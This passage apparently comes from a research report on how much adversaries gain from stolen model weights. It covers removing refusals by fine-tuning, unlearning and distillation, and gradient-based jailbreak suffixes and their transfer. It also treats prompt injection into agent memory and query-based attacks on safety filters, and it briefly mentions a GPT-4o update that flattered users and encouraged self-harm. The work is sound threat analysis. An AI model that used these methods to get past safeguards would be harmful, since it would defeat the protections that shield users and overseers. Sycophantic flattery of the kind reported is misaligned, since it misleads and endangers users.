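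An adversary who holds the weights doesn't have to show anyone the data they use for further training. They can also leave out the separate filters that companies run on a model's inputs and outputs. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these filters are trivial to disable. The owner also can't withdraw a flawed model once other people have its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month.

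### Four models an adversary could train

The table compares the choices for one adversary with one goal. For a public model, the "owner" is the developer who released it.

| Model to fine-tune | Capability at the start | What the owner can see | Can the owner withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original, from stolen weights | Everything the original can do, including abilities that its owner has only suppressed | Nothing after the theft | No |
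| The original, through the owner's service | The same, for whichever versions the owner offers | The training data and all later use | Yes |
| A distilled student | The student's own earlier training, plus what the teacher's answers conveyed | The prompts sent to the teacher, but no later training or use | Only to the teacher |
| A public open-weight model | What the developer released, often a few months behind the best closed models | At most the download | No |

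Among the alternatives to theft, a fine-tuning service gives an adversary the closest starting point, because the customer's examples change the real model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a closed model with such a service. But the customer can't freely choose the training procedure, download the tuned model, or tune a model that the owner hasn't made available.

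Researchers have little direct evidence about what thieves do with stolen weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025. Most of what researchers know about fine-tuning without an owner's supervision comes from open-weight models and from models they trained themselves.

### Removing refusals

Refusals are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts how researchers used an adapter to undo the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which training on ten examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service weakened a model's safeguards for less than $0.20.

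*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open weights leaves the more fundamental vulnerability untouched, since fine-tuning services have it too, but *MAIAM* considers the problem "far cheaper and irreversible" when the weights are public. The two prices don't support "far cheaper", although they come from different models and attacks. "Irreversible" is the better argument, because the owner of a service can delete the tuned model, close the account and check the next dataset more strictly, none of which is possible once the adversary has the weights.

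Defences built into the weights have not changed this much. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, including five that other researchers had trained to resist it, running 40 trials per combination to find good settings. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, because a model that agrees to everything but answers badly is of little use to an adversary. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the most effective attack on each model scored above 0.74.

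Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of defences against further training often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. When other researchers test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Even if a defence lasted thousands of steps, getting past it might take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

An adversary whose only problem with a public model is that it refuses requests therefore does not need to steal another. If the adversary also wants a more capable model, whether they need to steal one depends on how far fine-tuning can improve the public one.

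### How far fine-tuning can raise a public model

OpenAI examined this before it released gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an adversary with skilled staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They took the adversary's role and trained the model with OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. Rewarding it for complying with unsafe prompts brought its refusal rate on them close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and in cybersecurity, on 264 challenges from hacking competitions.

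In biology, the model's scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it no longer refused. Overall, it was still no better than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. It beat o3 by one point on one of four internal tests, did worse on the other three, and about equalled it on a set of external tests.

In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and abandoning good approaches too early, which a few hundred hacking exercises did not fix.

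OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The company was judging a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were fairly small and their tools simple. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open-weight models they used for comparison, so their results understate what an adversary could get from those models.

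The scores are out of date, since people can now download much stronger models than either gpt-oss or o3. The pattern of gains is more likely to last. Fine-tuning quickly brought out abilities that the model already had, but added much less where the model was weak. An adversary's results therefore depend heavily on the starting model, which is a reason to steal a better one. But as long as public models trail by only a few months, the thief gains only a few months' head start in most fields. That could be decisive for someone exploiting software flaws before defenders find them, but hardly for someone running scams.

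### Suppressed abilities in originals and students

An adversary has more reason to steal a model's weights if the owner has hidden one of the model's abilities. Besides training models to refuse, developers use "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge of a dangerous subject from a finished model. So far these methods have mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that researchers have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the subject.

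A simplified model shows how an ability can be absent from the outputs but present in the weights. Suppose a network's output for an input x is

a(x) + g·k(x),

where k(x) comes from a skill that took many parameters and a lot of training to learn, and g is a single weight that lets it through. Unlearning might just set g to 0. The output is then a(x), the same as that of a network that never had the skill. But the gradient for g is the slope of the error with respect to the output, multiplied by k(x), and k(x) is still there. If an adversary trains on examples that call for the skill, a few steps can turn g up again. A student that learned only from the outputs a(x) has no k(x) to turn up, and has to learn the skill from the beginning.

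Lee, Foote and colleagues found this pattern in real but small networks (*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, 2025). They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model of the same design on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one on texts in both languages, until the two gave nearly the same outputs. They also trained a randomly initialised student to imitate the English-only model in the same way.

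All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues then trained each on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen any. The same happened when they suppressed multiplication and division and permitted addition and subtraction. Two models can therefore produce nearly the same outputs and still differ greatly in what they can do after a little more training. An adversary who holds only a behavioural copy could not detect this difference from a fidelity score, however high.

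The bilingual model had learned to imitate a model that never had the unwanted skill, which real developers don't have. Lee and colleagues therefore tried three practical unlearning methods and distilled each suppressed model into a fresh student. The students relearned the suppressed skill more slowly than the models they were distilled from, but the benefit was smaller where the unlearning had worked badly. In arithmetic, one method left the model with 6.8% accuracy on the forbidden problems and only 62% on the permitted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method. The weaker method's student was also less resistant to relearning.

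These results overstate the difference an adversary would find in practice. Lee and colleagues trained their student models from random parameters, whereas people distilling a model normally start from a base model. If that base model has already learned the dangerous subject, training it on teacher outputs that omit the subject won't remove the knowledge. English and Korean are also easier to separate than, say, defensive and offensive computer security.

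Subliminal learning is also strongest when student and teacher began with the same parameters. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed that someone with the student's weight changes can identify the inherited trait without knowing what to look for. The method compares students trained on different datasets from the same teacher to find the change they share. This could help an adversary when a company has built a closed product on a public base model. But the experiments tested preferences for animals, which are much simpler than a suppressed skill such as Korean.

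### Abilities that were never in the weights

A thief can't recover knowledge the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered dual-use biology out of the training data instead of trying to suppress it afterwards. Their strictest filter removed 8–9% of documents. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

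The filtered models performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They resisted fine-tuning on the missing material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Those added safeguards soon failed even when the models were fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopaedia articles. The longest attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, or about $100 at an illustrative $3 per processor-hour. An adversary's main difficulty would be finding good training data rather than paying for computing.

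The filtered models could still use the answer when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing it. Adding another defence prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied passage together.

The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss are less encouraging. OpenAI removed some hazardous material and roughly halved several biology datasets, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did no worse on biology tests than its general ability would predict. The two results may be compatible, because a model can still learn a subject from half of a large dataset, and O'Brien and colleagues removed far more. Their models were also much smaller, and no one has yet shown that strict filtering works as well on a leading model. Where it does, stealing the weights would give an adversary no better starting point on the filtered subject than a public model, and possibly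 a worse one.

### What harmless answers can teach

Many abilities are intact in a model's weights, but the owner prevents customers from using them, for example by blocking dangerous answers with a filter. A student may still learn such an ability, even though its training data would contain no example of it. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that if the teacher's observed outputs don't represent a capability, a student's matching test score can't establish that the student has it. The score also can't establish that the student lacks it.

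Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, tested how much a student can learn from harmless answers alone. They started with public models that others had already altered not to refuse. They fine-tuned these on a closed model's answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight hazardous chemistry tasks. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that training closes:

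(student after training − student before) / (strong model − student before).

For instance, if the student improves from 1 to 2 on a scale where the strong model scores 5, it has closed 25% of the gap.

Llama 3.3 70B, trained on answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, closed 38.8% of the gap to an unrestricted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training Llama on textbooks or on its own answers closed little or none of the gap. Training it on Claude's answers about sciences further from chemistry closed less than 20%. This suggests that Llama learned chemistry and not just Claude's style.

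In a separate comparison, harmless answers closed 33.7% of the gap and harmful ones 50.9%, so the owner's safeguards, by withholding harmful answers, reduced the student's improvement by about a third. A better teacher more than offset this loss, as harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71.1% of the gap. The upper end of the scale is still Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that figure measures how close the student came to the older model, not to its actual teacher.

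Kaunismaa and colleagues also tried a system with very strict filters. It refused 99.92% of their first set of harmless questions, which would make it useless to honest chemists, but it answered enough of a second harmless set for the student to close 49.0% of the gap. The system's owner would have seen nothing obviously dangerous in these requests.

Another language model produced the scores by comparing written procedures, and nobody tried the procedures in a laboratory. Specialists who judged pairs of answers on four of the tasks agreed with the model's choice 88% of the time. That agreement is high enough to trust the comparisons between student models, but the scores don't measure how much any of those models would help a real attacker.

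For most purposes, an adversary can get the results of further training without stealing the original weights, but there are important exceptions. The adversary needs the weights least when a public model is nearly as capable as the closed one, because it can fine-tune the public model cheaply and unobserved. It needs them somewhat more for an ability that the owner withholds from customers, since a student model can learn only part of that ability from the closed model's answers on related topics. It needs them most for an ability that no public model has and that either remains in the weights after the owner has suppressed it or belongs to a model the owner has never made available.

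### When the exact weights matter

Even an adversary who needs the original weights may not need every bit of them. The main exception is someone who wants to reuse weight changes that another person computed, such as an adapter. An adapter adjusts particular weights in one model, so it depends on their order and scale.

The equivalent forms from earlier, 3·ReLU(2x − 4) and 6·ReLU(x − 2), both give 6 at x = 3. If an adapter trained for the first form adds 0.2 to the weight on x, the output at x = 3 rises to 7.8. The same addition in the second form raises it to 9.6. Rescaling the adapter would fix this, but only someone who knows how the two sets of weights correspond could do it.

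A distilled student has no such correspondence with its teacher, and its matrices may differ in number or size. *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the example of the many adapters people have made for Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator, which can't be applied directly to SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from it. *LoRA-X* (2025) and *Cross-LoRA* (2025) propose ways to move adapters between models without retraining, and *Cross-LoRA* does so even between different families such as Llama and Qwen. These methods align the weights of the two models, so they won't help an adversary who has a student and a stolen adapter but not the original model's weights.

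Close relatives of the original are often good enough. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) took the difference between a fine-tuned model m′ₛ and its base mₛ, and added it to another version of the base, mₜ:

mₜ + (m′ₛ − mₛ).

The result often performed about as well as the developer's own fine-tuned model built on mₜ. The two base models had different weights, but they came from the same family, and weights in the same positions still had similar functions. A thief with a slightly outdated copy of a model could therefore probably use an adapter made for the current one.

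Adapters also change what a thief needs to steal. If a company has built its product from a public base model and a private adapter, the thief can download the base and steal only the adapter, which may be less than 1% of the base's size. The adapter is useless without the base, so if the base is secret, the thief needs both.

Precision matters more to someone who wants to isolate what the owner's fine-tuning changed, because those changes can be very small. Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.370 to 0.374. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.05 in the thief's copies of the model before and after fine-tuning, that weight is 0.35 in both and the change is lost.

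A compressed copy is usually enough for an adversary who plans to train a new adapter. Training computes the gradients from the rounded weights, so the adapter fits the copy the adversary has and can make up for some of the damage from rounding. Practitioners routinely train adapters on models stored at 4 bits per weight.

A suppressed ability might be more fragile than the rest of the model, and Lee and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on this. They damaged suppressed models on purpose, replacing the parameters θ by

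(1 − α)·θ + αβ·N,

where N is random noise, α sets the amount of damage and β the strength of the noise. They then repaired each damaged model by training it on the suppressed model's outputs, and measured how quickly it relearned the missing skill. With α = 0.2, which shrinks every weight by a fifth and adds a little noise, Korean was already noticeably harder to recover. For multiplication and division, it took an α of 0.55 or more to make a meaningful difference. The ability faded gradually as the damage increased.

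Rounding does less damage than this. If the weights follow a bell curve and the largest is three standard deviations from the mean, simple rounding to 8 bits typically moves a weight by under 1% of a standard deviation, and rounding to 4 bits by about 12%. The comparison is rough, since rounding errors differ from uniform shrinkage and an adversary wouldn't retrain the copy on the suppressed outputs, but it suggests that a hidden skill would survive in an 8-bit copy and probably in a good 4-bit one. The adversary might need more training to bring it back.

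## When white-box attacks need the original weights

Fine-tuning gives an adversary their own modified model. In an attack, the adversary instead leaves the model unchanged and looks for an input that makes it fail, such as a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse (a jailbreak). In a white-box attack, the adversary uses a model's weights to compute such an input. An adversary who lacks the target model's weights can compute the input on a surrogate, a different model that stands in for the target, and hope that the target fails in the same way.

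### How gradients guide the search

Many later attacks on language models build on a method from Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The attacker adds a short string of tokens, called a suffix, to a request and searches for the suffix s that minimises

L(s) = −log p(t | q, s),

where q is the request, t is the beginning of an answer that the attacker wants, and p is the probability the model gives to t. This is the same cross-entropy loss that a distiller uses, but here the search changes the input and leaves the parameters fixed.

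The gradient of the loss L with respect to the input estimates how much L would change if the attacker replaced any one token with any other. A suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000 allow about 640,000 such replacements. An attacker who has the weights can estimate the effect of all of them by running the network once forwards and once backwards. The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes small changes and swapping a token is a large one. The attacker therefore runs the model on a sample of the promising replacements, keeps the best one and repeats the process.

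An attacker who sees only a model's outputs can't compute the gradient directly. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the usual substitute. The attacker tries an input close to the current one, keeps the change if the loss falls, and repeats, so each step takes at least one query. With images, the attacker can also estimate the gradient by slightly changing one value at a time. But an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours contains 150,528 values, so a single gradient would take about 150,000 queries. In practice, attackers use approximations that need fewer queries. If the system shows only whether it blocked the request, each query gives the attacker even less information.

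Attacks that use the target's own weights usually succeed. Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It worked on 98% of the new requests with the open model Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama 2 7B Chat. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents improved the search method. Their best version got up to 80% of a set of weapons-related requests past gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that serves as a filter, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Another version succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which its developers had trained to resist malicious instructions hidden in its input. The agents had developed that version on three unrelated models, but they still had to run it on the target's weights to find inputs that worked.

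Some attacks gain much less from the weights. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), a review of the risks of open models, notes that attempts to find out whether a particular record was in the training data are only marginally stronger against open-weight models than closed ones.

### Why an attack on one model can work on another

Researchers call it transfer when an input found on a surrogate also works on the target. For small changes to an input such as an image, its success depends on how well the two models' gradients line up. Suppose the attacker moves the input a short distance ε in the direction that lowers the surrogate's loss fastest. If g is the target's gradient at the same input, the target's loss changes by about

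−ε · ‖g‖ · cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. For a functionally equivalent copy, cos φ is 1. Two random directions among 150,528 dimensions almost always have a cosine between −0.01 and 0.01. If separately trained models had nothing in common, an attack on one would therefore barely affect the other.

Separately trained models have some things in common, but researchers disagree about which matter most for transferring attacks between them. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several theories from work on image classifiers, including similar gradients, model complexity, and a tendency to rely on the same fragile patterns in the data.

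For language models, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared internal representations, the activations with which a model encodes its input. They fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each of 20 open-weight models and recorded, for each prompt, the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is then

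(neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either model).

They also tried 10,329 existing jailbreak prompts on every model, collecting ten answers to each. The more strongly a prompt worked on one model, the more likely it was to work on another, and this pattern was more reliable between similar models. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. Similarity therefore seems sufficient for transfer but not necessary.

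Strengthening an attack on the surrogates improves its success on other models only up to a point. When Zou and colleagues ran their search for longer, success on other models rose during the first half and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates was still decreasing slowly. The suffix had probably started to overfit to quirks that only the surrogates had.

### Surrogates trained on the target's answers

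An adversary can make a surrogate more like the target by distilling the target. Zou and colleagues suggested that distillation had accidentally helped their attack. They generated their adversarial suffixes using Vicuna, whose developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, and a few similar models. Counting a request as successful if any of several suffixes worked, they succeeded on 87% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 47% to GPT-4, but only 2% to Anthropic's Claude 2. They noted that Vicuna was in some sense a distilled version of GPT-3.5, and that attacks on image classifiers were already known to transfer well between distilled models.

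Their other results make the distillation theory less convincing. Suffixes optimised on Vicuna alone worked on 34% of requests to GPT-3.5, but also on 32% of requests to Google's PaLM 2, which had not supplied Vicuna's training data. PaLM 2 had eight chances to comply with each request, which inflates its figure. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a newer suffix optimised on Vicuna worked on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but rarely worked on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. That fits the distillation theory, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was also the oldest of the four models and may have been the easiest to attack.

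Angell and colleagues tested the idea with three pairs of open models from different families. They trained each student on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless prompts, and on refusals the student had written itself so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. When Qwen 2.5 14B learned from Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models shared about 44 of a typical prompt's 100 nearest neighbours before training and about 59 afterwards.

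Jailbreaks that were strong on the student then worked better on the teacher in all three pairs. This was true of existing prompts and of new ones that Angell and colleagues optimised with the student's gradients. An adversary could therefore prepare an attack without sending the target any harmful requests until the attack itself. But the experiment doesn't show how well a distilled surrogate substitutes for the real weights, because Angell and colleagues didn't compare these attacks with ones optimised on the teacher. They also didn't test any commercial models.

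Training can't produce a perfect surrogate. Jagielski and Papernot describe an experiment in which researchers ran the owner's training procedure twice, with the same data and architecture, and got two different models. Random starting values, the order of the examples and small variations in the hardware's arithmetic were enough to make the models differ.

### Images that transfer and images that don't

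Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) provide the most extensive evidence against such attacks transferring between models, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. They studied more than 40 open models that take both images and text, and used gradients to find images that made the models comply with harmful requests. An image optimised on one model always worked on that model, but almost never on any other. An image optimised on eight models at once worked on all eight, but still not on models outside the group.

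Schaeffer and colleagues found that attack images transferred only between nearly identical models. In one test, the models had the same starting parameters and differed only in some extra training data. Without the image, the other models' answers scored about 15% for harmful usefulness. With it, they scored 40–60%, compared with 87.5% for the model the image was made for. Training the same model further also weakened the effect. After three passes through the data instead of one, the image raised the score only from about 30% to 40%. When they made an image to attack eight close relatives of a target together, it did reach nearly the maximum score on the target, except on one whose training had an additional stage.

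*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers an explanation for why text had transferred so much better. Its experiments replaced the words of an attack with optimised vectors fed directly into the model's internal representation. These vectors worked on the source model but not on others, even when they had the right length. Separately trained models can represent the same idea in different internal coordinates, so a vector that is meaningful in one model may be meaningless in another, whereas words are the same for both. Schaeffer's images may behave more like vectors than words, because these models convert an image into vectors before the language model processes it.

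But newer image attacks do transfer, at least when the goal is different. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to make a model describe a different scene. They used three public image encoders as surrogates and didn't query the targets while constructing the attack. Its success rate averaged 77% across ten leading models, and was 77% on GPT-5.4 and 82% on Claude 4.6. An older method with the same surrogates averaged 36%, so a better search, not closer surrogates, produced much of the improvement. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) reports success rates of 93% on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, also without queries during construction.

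Making a model misdescribe an image is probably easier than making it break its rules. Image encoders from different companies have to recognise the same objects, and Nie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model's description was similar enough to that of the intended scene. A jailbreak also has to overcome the model's training to refuse. The image results are therefore compatible with Schaeffer's, but they show that image attacks don't always need the target's weights.

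### Text attacks on newer models

Recent results for text are mostly worse for an attacker who has only a surrogate model. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads. Attacks optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, worked about 22–36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The test included only attacks that had already succeeded on Qwen3-4B, so the low rates are not due to a failure to find attacks that worked on that model.

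*SALSA* (2026) trained a generator on successful suffixes from three families of open models and reached a 45% success rate on GPT-4o, 23 points above the best competing set-up. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result may not carry over to current models. *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models* (2026) found that attacks worked better when the surrogate was a plausible relative of the closed model, such as an open model from the same developer, than when it was chosen at random.

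### Comparing the attacker's positions

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) make the fairest comparison in *One Leak Away*. They fine-tuned eight public chat models separately on five tasks, then attacked the resulting 40 models with 100 harmful requests. The table shows their results averaged over the eight model families. The AutoDAN attack tries variations of a prompt and uses the model's loss to choose among them.

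| Weights the attacker used | Attack from Zou and colleagues | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|
| The target's own | 50% | 60% |
| The public model it came from | 22% | 37% |
| A group of other models | 13% | No figure |

Both attacks succeeded about twice as often with the target's own weights as with its parent's. The 13% for other models depends heavily on one family, Llama 2 7B, where the attack reached 40%, compared with an average of 9% on the rest. Tan and colleagues counted a transferred attack only if it had also worked on the model it came from, which can only lower the figures in the bottom two rows. But *Snare* (2026) also found that suffixes transferred much less well between a base model and a version with an adapter, so even modest changes to the weights can make an attack fail.

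A better method can make up for not having the exact weights. Tan and colleagues designed an attack that uses the parent model and several fine-tuned versions of it to find jailbreak prompts likely to keep working after further fine-tuning. Its success rate averaged 76%, well above the average for either attack that used the target's own weights, although AutoDAN with those weights still beat it in four of the eight families. Keeping the final weights secret may therefore do little to protect a closed product built on a public model from jailbreaks. The comparison included no version of Tan and colleagues' attack that used the target's own weights, so it doesn't show how much more a thief could have achieved with them.

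An attack can also succeed with queries alone. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, the UK government's AI Security Institute attacked the filters that protect Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, seeing only whether each request was blocked. The answers it then obtained to hazardous biology questions scored an average of 68% with Anthropic's system and 76% with GPT-5. The attacks took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries and cost $330 and $210, respectively. But the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans, and an ordinary account would probably have lost access after so many blocked requests.

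People can also find jailbreaks by hand. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had broken every leading model it tested, in ten minutes to seven hours. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Closed models often have extra filters around them, so this difference doesn't measure how much gradients help.

The attacker's options can't be ranked from these studies because they measured success differently and allowed different numbers of attempts. Tan and colleagues counted harmful answers from small open models, the AI Security Institute marked answers for technical detail, and Nie and colleagues compared descriptions of pictures. Transfer attacks have low success rates on current closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, but only the developers and others with access to the weights can measure how much higher the rates would be for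 an attacker who had stolen them.

### When exactness pays

An attacker who can make many attempts has little need for the target's exact weights. If each input from a surrogate has an independent 5% chance of working on the target, 50 different inputs give a 92% chance of at least one success. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figure would be lower. An attacker with only one attempt, such as someone who plants an instruction in a document that a company's agent will read once, has only a 5% chance of success. With the target's weights, they could test thousands of versions on their own computers and use the one that worked most reliably.

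Even with the original weights, an attacker would have to reproduce the system around the model. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that hide instructions in an agent's memory. It optimised the attacks for GPT-5-mini, then used them unchanged on the larger GPT-5. With one type of memory system, the success rate fell only from 80% to 70%. With another, which needed more precise formatting, it fell from 85% to zero. The target's weights would help an attacker get the formatting right, but the attack could still fail if they guessed the wrong memory system.

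Exact weights also help an attacker who must avoid leaving a record. Searching for a working input by querying the target can produce hundreds of thousands of suspicious requests, and training a distilled surrogate requires many harmless ones. A public surrogate leaves no record with the target's owner until the attacker uses the finished input, but that input is less likely to work. The attacker needs the target's own weights to test the input on the real model without leaving the owner a record.

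The remaining case is a safeguard outside the model, such as a filter. The main model's weights contain no information about how a filter makes its decisions, so a thief who wants to manipulate the owner's system, and not just run the stolen model, still has to get past the filter. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, built a system with filters. Their attacks succeeded 71% of the time when they could query it, but only 33% when they had no access to it. An attacker who can't query a text filter would benefit from stealing the filter's weights, which would allow the kind of search that reached 80% against gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

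Image filters may be easier to defeat without any theft. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to identify unsafe pictures, and reduced its detection rate from 76% to 9% by altering the pictures using only public surrogate models. For text, the AI Security Institute found the main model's refusals much easier to get past than the filters, so stealing only the main model's weights helps an attacker with the easier of the two.

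## When interpretability needs the original weights

Some adversaries want to understand a model more than they want to use or attack it. A rival might want to know how it performs a task, and an intelligence agency might want to know whether its developer hid something in it. Interpretability methods help by reading or changing what happens inside a model between input and output. Auditors use the same methods for legitimate reasons.

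### What the methods read and change

For each token, a layer of a language model produces a list of several thousand activations, the hidden vector h. Many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in the space of these vectors. To find the direction for harmful requests, researchers run the model on harmful and harmless prompts, average the hidden vectors of each group, and subtract one average from the other. They can also train a linear probe, a simple classifier with the score

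w·h + b,

where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. The probe labels a prompt harmful if the score is positive.

Researchers can also use a direction to change behaviour. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to h, which makes the associated behaviour more likely. If r is a direction of length 1, replacing h by h − (r·h)r removes that direction from h and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Someone who holds the weights can make the removal permanent by editing the matrices that write to h.

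A circuit is a group of components, such as attention heads, that together produce a behaviour. To test whether a head belongs to a circuit, researchers replace its activations with its average activations on scrambled inputs and measure how much worse the model performs.

A model's outputs don't reveal its internal directions or circuits, and sometimes they don't even show what the model has learned. For *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained small student models on mathematics solutions from teachers that blended a reasoning model with a short-answer model. As the blend shifted towards the short-answer model, the solutions became shorter and lost reflective phrases such as "wait" at about the same point. The students' outputs changed in the same way, so they couldn't show whether the students had learned to reflect or just to write at length.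 Kim and colleagues compared the students' adapter weights and found a set of directions that the students shared as long as the teacher still reflected. Deleting these directions cut the reflective phrases to between 0.2% and 10% of their earlier level. It usually changed the format of the answers too, so even the weights didn't fully separate learning to reflect from learning to write at length.

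### Why a rotated copy is enough

Parameters that differ from the original's only by a symmetry are as good as the original for nearly all of this work. Let R be a rotation, so that RᵀR is the identity matrix, and suppose the next layer multiplies h by a matrix M. Someone could change the weights so that the first layer produces Rh and the next one multiplies by MRᵀ. The result is the same as before:

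(MRᵀ)(Rh) = Mh.

A probe adapts in the same way. If w becomes Rw, then

(Rw)·(Rh) = wᵀRᵀRh = w·h.

For example, let h = (3, 1) and w = (2, 1), which gives a score of 7. A quarter turn changes h to (−1, 3) and w to (−1, 2), and the score is still 7. The old probe (2, 1) would give the rotated vector a score of 1. (Rotations work only where matrices alone act on h. If a function such as ReLU acts on each entry, the weights allow only reordering and positive rescaling.)

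Someone who holds the rotated model can train a new probe on its activations, using the same labelled prompts, and the training will find Rw without their knowing R. They need R only to reuse a probe trained on the original model. Rotation also preserves the angles between directions, so concepts that were close together stay close.

### Similar outputs from different internals

A functionally equivalent copy offers a weaker guarantee, and an ordinary student offers none. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that if two models give identical probabilities for every input, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden vectors, under a condition that language models easily meet. A probe on one model's final layer therefore has an exact counterpart in the other model. The theorem doesn't cover earlier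 layers, where the two models could compute the same result with different circuits.

They also prove that nearly identical probabilities guarantee nothing, even about the final layer. A small example loosely based on their proof shows why. Two classifiers recognise cats, dogs, trucks and ships, using hidden vectors with two entries. The first represents cats by (1, 0), dogs by (0, 1), trucks by (−1, 0) and ships by (0, −1). The second swaps the vectors for dogs and trucks. Each classifier computes a label's logit as the dot product of the hidden vector and ten times that label's vector.

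Given a cat, both classifiers assign "cat" a probability above 99.99%, and the KL divergence between their output distributions is less than 0.0005. But the opposite of a cat is a truck in the first classifier's representation and a dog in the second's. No linear map can turn one arrangement into the other, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite. Someone who studied the second classifier would therefore draw the wrong conclusions about the first.

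The difference shows up in the logits. For a cat, the first classifier gives "dog" a logit of 0 and "truck" −10, while the second gives "dog" −10 and "truck" 0. These logits all become tiny probabilities, so the difference has little effect on a student trained on probabilities. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) compared students trained on a teacher's probabilities with students trained on its logits. On synthetic data, both kinds were 99.9% accurate. They were also scored on how well a linear map connects their hidden vectors to the teacher's, where 1 means fully. The students trained on probabilities scored 0.58 and those trained on logits scored 0.999. On small photographs, the scores were 0.52 and 0.77. An adversary who receives only text is in a worse position than either kind of student.

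### What students share with their teachers

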